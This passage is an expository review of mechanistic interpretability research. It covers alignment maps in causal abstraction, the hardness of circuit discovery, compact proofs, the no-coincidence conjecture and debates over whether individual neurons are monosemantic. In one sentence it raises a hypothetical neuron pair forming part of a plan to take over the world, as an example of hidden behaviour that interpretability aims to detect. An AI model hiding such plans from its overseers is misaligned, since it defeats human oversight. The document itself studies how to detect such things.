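The right part is hard to find because a network may not store the order in a few neurons. Researchers therefore first apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activations h. They swap some entries of φ(h) and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Researchers who choose a φ that leaves h unchanged assume that particular neurons hold the order, while those who choose a rotation assume that a set of directions holds it. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows φ to be an arbitrarily complicated non-linear function.

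Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on φ, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
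4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running the network or the algorithm on real inputs, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. The assumptions seem fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

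Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can behave like a lookup table. It detects which inputs a swap has combined, and φ⁻¹ converts the result into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The swap test then succeeds even though φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The experiments show that this can happen with maps that a computer can learn. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear φ, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, since these models don't solve the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results at every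 stage of training.

If φ is restricted to rotations, the test can fail, which makes it informative again. A rotation came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and its score during training roughly followed the model's ability. In another experiment, the network had to decide whether the inputs matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With a rotation, the accuracy for two of the proposed algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate steps were no longer available there as directions. With a non-linear map, this difference between layers disappeared.

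But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. A rotation will miss any concept stored non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such concepts. Even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so it may also have done part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view because its results follow the model's performance, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

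Testing φ on unfamiliar data is another way to detect a map that works like a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ with one set of names and tested it with different names, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others. However, some of their maps for random networks did generalise to new examples with familiar names, so whether the test works depends on how the new data differs from the training data.

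These results weaken the case for causal abstraction as a complete test, but they leave much of it intact. A research team could still require that φ is a rotation, that it works on new names, and that the same procedure fails on a random network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also criticizes causal abstraction for being all or nothing, which means it can't be used to show that one imperfect explanation of a network is better than another. The paper suggests that distances between the values networks compute could be used to make such comparisons.

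### How hard it is to find the best circuit

Even after researchers settle what counts as a good circuit, they still have to find one. They can't try every subset of neurons, because even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Many problems with huge search spaces have fast solutions, but it isn't obvious in advance whether this one does.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed a wide range of circuit discovery problems for networks made of MLP layers. In one of the most basic, we are given a network M, an input x and a number u, and must find a circuit C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), if one exists. C is M with all but the chosen neurons set to zero, and it has to match M's output only on x.

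Even this problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve it for every network in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Some circuit problems belong to a class that is probably harder still. The problem remains intractable even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of guaranteed approximation for many of these problems, so researchers generally can't settle for a circuit that is nearly as small as possible.

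Other circuits are easy to find. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. To find one, a researcher puts the neurons in any order. The whole network reproduces its own behaviour and the empty circuit does not, so removing neurons in that order must break the behaviour at some point. The researcher removes half of the neurons, then removes more if the behaviour survives or puts some back if it doesn't. Each test halves the range in which the breaking point must lie, so a network with a million neurons needs only about 20 tests. The search identifies one neuron that the circuit needs, but the circuit may still contain many that it doesn't.

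The hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that finding circuits in trained networks is hard. A proof of this kind may rely on networks constructed to encode some other difficult problem, and training might produce networks with more helpful structure. Problems that are hard in the worst case can still have good practical solutions. For example, delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the best route is NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate some of their circuit-finding problems into well-studied ones that have good practical methods.

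They used worst-case analysis because so little is known about which networks are easy. They also think it reflects real difficulties, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent with one another. That evidence is suggestive, but a method can perform badly for reasons unrelated to computational hardness, such as a poor choice of replacement for the ablated parts.

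The results also give no reason to favor human experts over automated methods, because if no algorithm can quickly find the smallest circuit in some network, a person is unlikely to do so either. They are therefore a stronger argument against requiring the smallest circuit than against automation.

Hadad and colleagues have since built automated methods that come with guarantees. They were worried that a circuit might match the network on the inputs researchers happened to test and fail on others very close to them. Their definition of an input-robust circuit requires agreement throughout a region:

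‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with the rest of the network held at constant values, and δ is the largest acceptable error. The method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then uses existing verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ in that region. A second guarantee covers the choice of constant values, which researchers otherwise make somewhat arbitrarily. It requires the circuit to keep working for every combination of values that the removed parts could take on inputs from the region.

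Hadad and colleagues' basic algorithm removes one component at a time and keeps the removal if the software can still certify the circuit. Repeating this until no single component can be removed takes a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of components, and each check can be slow. Even then, as the logic-gate example showed, removing two components together might leave a smaller circuit that still works. They also give methods for stronger kinds of minimality. On vision models commonly used to test verification software, they certified circuits over whole regions, while tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling.

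The guarantee shows that a program can establish whether a circuit agrees with a network, which is one part of whether an explanation is right, without a person inspecting each circuit. It doesn't cover what the circuit means or whether the circuit is unique.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer. They trained the models from different seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

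Researchers worked out how one model finds the largest number in its input, then confirmed the account on the other models. The attention head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. If the input is 5, 60, 12 and 9, nearly all the attention goes to 60.

The aim was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. One way is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but it would be infeasible for a large language model. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works to cover many sequences at once.

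Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this design, never outputs a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on a particular model. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the computation this run needed. Wherever the explanation left something out, the program had to use the worst possible value for it. This is stricter than setting the missing part to zero or its average.

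One proof, which they call cubic, uses the fact that the model consists of a single head plus a direct path from input to output. They could show that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model handles all the relevant ones correctly, it must also be right about sequences that mix them. The sub-cubic proofs go further and use the discovery that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The average results were:

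| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than running every sequence and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter but loses much more.

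The last two rows show how understanding a model can improve a bound without making the proof longer. Suppose a program has to find the lowest possible value of y + (−y), with y between 0 and 10. If it takes the worst case of each term separately, it uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second and gets −10, although the sum is always 0. If researchers know that the second term depends mainly on y, they can move that part into the first term before taking the worst case. Gross and colleagues used a trick of this kind where their explanation implied that some part of the model hardly varied, and the guarantee rose from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

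They also compared models using proofs of the same kind. Some of these proofs replace the matrix that controls attention with a simpler one that depends only on the size of each number. Models for which this approximation was more accurate tended to have tighter bounds. Proofs can thus be used to score explanations, with less faithful explanations scoring lower.

This is a counterexample to a strong version of the sceptical argument. People devised the explanation and the proof strategies, but a program applied them to 151 models, and the researchers validated the approach on another 604 models that took sequences of other lengths. They didn't have to assume that the finding would transfer, because if a model had worked differently, the proof would still have been valid but would have given a poor bound, revealing the problem.

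The method has not yet worked on anything like a language model, and Gross and colleagues identify a serious obstacle, which is that small errors with no pattern can add up. Ten errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but in the worst case they add up to 10, and a proof has to allow for the worst case. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. More layers would give the errors more chances to combine. There may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel in practice, so Gross and colleagues suggest looking for arguments about typical errors instead.

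### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to develop such arguments. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

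The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit is made of logic gates and gives a different output for every input, so it can be run backwards. These circuits are unrelated to the ones researchers look for inside neural networks. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

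This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that this never happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

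The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V that can accept every circuit with the property, if given a suitable piece of reasonably short text π, called the "advice". For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept. If this is true, then whenever a circuit has this very unlikely property, there is a reason that a program can check.

V may accept some circuits that lack the property, provided that this is rare among random circuits, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The weaker requirement makes the conjecture plausible. A separate post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that with one further assumption, a slightly weakened version would imply arbitrarily stronger ones.

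The connection to neural networks is an analogy. A trained network predicts far better than a random one, which is also a very unlikely property, so the Alignment Research Center expects the network's structure to contain a reason for it. The center wants explanations that cover the whole network, and doesn't think these explanations can assume that features are directions. People don't need to understand the explanations. A program would use them to detect when a model produces an answer for an unusual reason, or to estimate the probability of rare failures.

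If this worked, it would avoid the sceptic's fourth premise, because nobody would have to judge whether an explanation was satisfying. It would also avoid much of the worry about alien concepts. But people would still have to specify the task, and they might not get the kind of understanding that most interpretability researchers want.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would leave several questions open. The advice might exist but be too hard to find, as can happen with small circuits. A circuit might also have several acceptable pieces of advice, so the conjecture doesn't imply that there is one correct explanation. Real networks also process inputs such as people's conversations with a chatbot, which are much less tidy than random bits. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way to handle such inputs among the things the center still needs.

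The organisation says that if the conjecture turned out to be false for a reason that reflects its underlying idea, rather than a flaw in how it was written down, its researchers might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in their sense and start on something else.

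## What individual neurons respond to

The sceptic's first premise is that neurons mix unrelated things, so reading them one at a time reveals little about what a network computes. Most of the field came to accept this between 2020 and 2023, because researchers had a theory of why training would produce such neurons and measurements that seemed to confirm it. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026, since revised) argued that the field had misread this evidence. He had helped produce the evidence by co-writing "Zoom In" and starting the 2023 OpenAI project in which a language model wrote descriptions of neurons. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

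### Why researchers expected mixed neurons

Elhage and colleagues supplied the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread published in September 2022. They trained networks so small that they could see everything the networks had learned. In one example the input is a list of five numbers, x₁ to x₅, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature that is absent has strength 0. The network has to compress the five numbers into two and then recover all five:

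h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column wᵢ for each feature. Each column is a direction in a plane, and an active feature moves h in its direction. To recover a feature, the network measures how far h points in that feature's direction, adds a constant from b and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the average value of the loss

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

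where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the researchers choose in advance.

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. The network can use these to represent two features and ignore the other three, or it can spread all five around a circle, 72 degrees apart, in a pentagon. To see which is better, suppose the features are equally important, each is either 0 or 1, and b is zero.

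If only feature 1 is active, the pentagon gives it the correct value of 1. Its two neighbours get cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0. The two features farther away get cos 144° ≈ −0.81, which ReLU turns into 0. The loss is therefore 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19. The network with two perpendicular features has no loss when one of those two is active and a loss of 1 when one of the other three is active, for an average of 0.6. So the pentagon is better here. Without ReLU it would be worse, because the negative values would also count as errors and bring its loss to 1.5.

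If all five features are active, their directions cancel, so the pentagon network outputs 0 for every feature and has a loss of 5. The other network still gets two features right and has a loss of 3.

Overlap therefore lowers the loss when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. If each feature is independently active a tenth of the time, exactly one is active in about 80 per cent of the cases where any are. The loss, averaged over every combination, is about 0.14 for the pentagon and 0.30 for the network that ignores three features.

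Elhage and colleagues found the same change in trained networks. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important of the five at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon.

Representing features this way causes interference between them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that represents "dog", "heart" and "apple" this way and might mistake a dog together with a heart for an apple. In the pentagon, if two features that aren't neighbours are both active, each comes out at only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them comes out at 0.62.

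Each coordinate of h responds to at least four of the five features. Nothing about those features explains why they share a coordinate, since any arrangement of the five around the circle works equally well. If large networks did the same thing, a list of what activates a neuron would be close to useless.

However, the toy model shows only that overlap can be useful. Its features were chosen in advance and made independent of one another. In photographs, dogs, fur and tails occur together, which can lead training to group related features. The toy model leaves out this effect.

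### The early measurements

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in "Zoom In". It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. People could interpret many neurons in the network's early layers, but almost none in its last layer.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata says meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. His own project at OpenAI scored machine-written descriptions of neurons and, by its most generous measure, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

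*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, small combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition, while middle layers had neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature.

A neuron that is easy to interpret may not matter much to a network's performance. DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, including ones that responded to a single class, such as cats. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), losing these class-specific neurons made little difference to performance. Other neurons may have detected the same classes, but the experiment showed that the neurons people find easiest to interpret may be a poor guide to what a network depends on.

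None of these measurements showed why neurons were hard to read. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier example of a layer that multiplies two quantities. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another case, in which features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, so one neuron responds to several features. Poor tools could also make a simple neuron look polysemantic.

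### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata had seen the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

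These further images are better evidence than the original ones because the descriptions "cats and cars" and "V-shapes" fit the original images equally well, but only "V-shapes" predicts that the neuron will respond to flames.

Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit in which a car detector feeds neurons that mostly detect dogs. In "Zoom In", he and his co-authors had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car signal in unrelated neurons. If so, some later part of the network should combine those neurons to recover the signal, but Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 does this. The network has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which would explain why a car detector feeds neurons that mostly respond to dogs. "Zoom In" showed no other circuit of this kind, and to his knowledge nobody has published another.

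He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a researcher who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

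This is easier to interpret than superposition, because a researcher who knows one of the neuron's uses can look for the others nearby, whereas in the toy model knowing one feature gives no clue to the rest. But the researcher still has to find them all. Describing the neuron as an "iy" detector will be wrong about "do it yourself", regardless of why the neuron responds to both.

To test his account, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 on the same data and at the same size, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If the original network had mixed features within neurons because it lacked room, these changes should not have helped so much, since they added no room.

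He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. According to the superposition hypothesis, each neuron in the smaller versions should instead have responded to more unrelated things.

This is the strongest part of his case because the two explanations lead to different predictions. Its weakness is that the results depend on someone's judgment of which neurons are easy to interpret, and the person reporting the results also proposed the hypothesis.

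The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so whether a network's neurons are readable seems to depend on its design. Results from AlexNet, a still older image classifier, are consistent with this. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that people also found easier to understand. The paper attributes this to AlexNet spreading its representations over many neurons, but it doesn't settle whether a better architecture would have prevented this.

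### Nine in ten neuron poles

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

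He attaches several caveats to these numbers, mostly about how weak an activation has to be before researchers can ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, for illustration, that its activation is between 6 and 10 for the Titanic, between 3 and 6 for other voyages, and between 1 and 3 for steam engines. If we count only activations above 60 per cent of the maximum, the neuron responds to one subject. If we lower the threshold to 10 per cent, it responds to three related subjects. We could instead count the top 1 per cent of activations, but then the answer would depend on how often our text mentions the Titanic.

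Poor tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The Titanic neuron was sometimes active on text that seemed unrelated to ships, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool analyzed only the preceding text, so it did not detect that the neuron's activity predicted the next word.

Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one because early readers wanted at least a rough number. In smaller samples he studied more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

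Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Part of this disagreement is about how to count meanings. Cammarata treats "do it yourself" as one of the offshoots of "iy", but a stricter researcher would count two meanings. The stricter count would lower the share of neurons with one meaning, perhaps by a lot, but Cammarata could still be right that neurons group related things rather than arbitrary ones. Nanda's objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on a short description of each neuron.

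The essay also attracted much stronger praise, including from an OpenAI employee who thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Some of the excitement came from the apparent rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable. They come from different models. The first measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, and the second measures whether the things that activate it belong together. The second also scores a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron with a different meaning for each counts as two clean units.

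Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. The 2023 project's figure was 1.7 per cent. Because both figures come from the same model, the increase must be due to better tools, a more generous standard, or both, rather than to newer models having cleaner neurons.

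With 500 neurons, chance alone could move the estimate by about four percentage points in either direction, which is much smaller than both the gap and the uncertainty about the standard. Separating the two causes would require applying the 2023 measure to the new descriptions, or having people judge both sets without knowing which method produced each description.

### Which activations matter

The audit depended heavily on ignoring weak activations, so it matters whether those activations affect what the network does. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has many small MLPs and each token passes through only a few of them. The study came out on 10 November as a companion to the essay. Cammarata is one of its authors and all of them work at Goodfire, so it isn't an independent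 check.

Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations for each input in these small MLPs raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above the 97th percentile of their own range or, on the negative side, below the 3rd.

A researcher can therefore ignore most weak activations and still account for most of what the model does. But this may fall just short of the standard Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt set in their debate with Nanda, which was to keep about 99 per cent of the model's improvement over a crude baseline. With the same illustrative losses as before, 7.0 for the baseline and 2.0 for the model, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss keeps 98.8 per cent of that improvement, so by their standard the discarded activations could still contain something important. The experiment also only removes activations, so researchers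 still need to explain the remaining 7.8 per cent.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, and grouped activations with similar patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. The others had only a few important modes. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornado.

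This partly answers the complaint about a loose definition, because the grouping depends on what the network does with an activation, not on whether a person thinks two texts are alike. But a grouping procedure with coarse enough settings can find a few groups in almost anything. Tigges and colleagues therefore also tested random directions, which each combine many neurons, as a baseline. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the result would reflect the procedure. The more modes random directions have compared with neurons, the stronger the evidence that neurons are natural units.

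### How well the descriptions predict

Research agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. In the first, a language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

Using a description of a neuron to pick out the passages that activate it is fairly easy when the other passages are random. A judge who knows only that the neuron has something to do with ships can tell a passage about the Titanic from a random recipe, but would need a much better description to tell it from a passage about the Lusitania.

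Neurons that are rarely active also pose a problem. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge will probably pick out the one where the neuron is active, along with about 50 where it isn't. This accuracy shows that a description contains a lot of information, but it isn't enough for finding rare cases in ordinary text.

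In a second, harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement could undo only 8 of them, the predicted values would undo about 5.8. The figure excludes damage that even the best replacement could not undo, as well as everything the neuron does at weaker activations.

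It is still impressive, because a vague description would not give the right strength at each token. It is also closer to what interpretability researchers need, because it measures how much of the neuron's effect on the model the description preserves.

In the third test, a language model used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that merely summarised existing examples would be unlikely to do this. But the test doesn't check for other uses a neuron might have. Someone who thought the Colorado neuron was only about Colorado could still write text about Colorado that activated it strongly.

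The three results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a short description usually covers the activations that matter most. This claim is easier to defend than the stronger one in the essay's title.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Researchers usually study a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the output.

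After training, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream. If w mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would tend to add both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Superposition would involve a lot of this cancellation.

Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

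This doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons respond to only one thing. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, because the two prompts share only their answer, but it does the same thing in both cases.

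This neuron adds "John" to the output, but an automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". Some of the neurons that seemed uninterpretable in earlier studies may have had a simple effect that nobody looked for. A description of the output is also incomplete, because it leaves out when the neuron adds "John".

Some researchers had thought that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap also tested this, by moving a neuron's output to other layers, and found that it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.

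The other objection was that networks spread facts over many neurons. Experiments confirmed that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons that are still individually interpretable.

Their study comes from a different organisation than Goodfire's and uses a different test, so the agreement between the two adds some support to the finding. Both studies still rely on a person or program to judge what is related to what. A sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons as detectors of harmful text, which doesn't depend on that judgement.

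### Combinations of neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, we might not understand the network. Nanda worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks.

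The example is deliberately artificial, but real models have the same problem. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and far more groups of three. Nobody can check them all, and describing each neuron on its own doesn't show which groups matter.

Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where each placed piece limits what the next can be. He suggests that understanding the whole network may even be easier than understanding only the parts we care about. He also thinks that a category like "deception" is probably too crude, and that researchers will have to find out what smaller components contribute to it. He calls it highly speculative that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, which seems right, since his evidence so far is mainly about single neurons.

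A more modest approach is to pick one behaviour and find the neurons that produce it. Arora and colleagues did this earlier in 2026, with a task in which a model must choose the right verb form. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". In harder examples, other nouns come between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons and another 40 to test them.

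To test a circuit, researchers replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. This is calculated in the same way as the share of loss explained, using a model with every neuron set to its average activation as the baseline. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. If the preference then disappears, the neurons outside the circuit can't produce it on their own.

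A circuit of about 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons was enough to control its choice, and a circuit of about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. If each neuron were an arbitrary mixture, we would expect to need many more to separate singular from plural, because the unrelated parts of their contributions would have to cancel out.

Circuits of neurons were also about as small as circuits of SAE entries, unlike in earlier work. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which belong to the residual stream and have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method to estimate how much each neuron matters. The older method averages a neuron's estimated influence over a series of steps between two inputs, which makes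 it slow and noisy. The new one replaces the nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs only a single pass. They used the approximation only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model.

So part of the case against neurons came from measuring the wrong thing, which supports Cammarata's general complaint about tools. Neurons also have an advantage over SAEs because they are the parts the network uses and leave no reconstruction error to explain.

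In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small, interpretable sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step from the city to the state, and they could change the answer by changing those neurons' activations.

Choosing between "are" and "is" is a simple task. The tests also left the attention heads working normally, so the circuits explain only the part of the behaviour that happens in MLP layers. Finding a small circuit for one behaviour also doesn't rule out Nanda's neuron for socks. Someone has to suspect a behaviour and collect examples of it before this method can find the neurons responsible.

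The choice of examples affects the other studies too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the two Goodfire texts but recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability to explain, and if possible anticipate, harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may fail in such a situation, just as the BERT neuron's apparent meaning disappeared on another dataset. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures.

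### Defining one concept without a human reader

All of these results depend on what counts as a single thing. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both turned out to involve words with "pr".

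This shows how easily a researcher can miss a connection, but a determined researcher might also find one between any two things. If we assume that every mixed neuron has a concept nobody has found yet, no neuron could count against the theory. Cammarata does allow that some mixed neurons may not have a single concept, since he lists superposition and bad learning among the possible causes of polysemanticity. But he still needs a way to tell whether a proposed concept is real or was contrived to fit the neuron.

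A label for what a neuron responds to can be tested by prediction. If the proposed label is "V-shapes", a program can generate new images with and without V-shapes and record the neuron's response. A label invented to fit the old examples will usually fail on new ones. People or machines can propose the label, and no one has to find it natural or satisfying.

However, this tests whether a description is accurate, not whether it describes one concept. "Cats, or the fronts of cars" would also be accurate for a neuron that responded to only those two things. We could require descriptions to be short, but length depends on the language. English has a word for "vehicle" but none for the pose that a car and a dog can share. A neuron that can be described in one English word may take a paragraph to describe in another vocabulary, including the one that would best suit the network.

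The alternative is to group inputs by how the network processes them. Two inputs belong together if they activate the neuron through the same earlier neurons and the later neurons use the result in the same way, which is roughly how Tigges and colleagues define a mode. Shone and Dunlap instead group inputs for which the neuron contributes the same thing to the output. A program can apply either definition without interpreting English.

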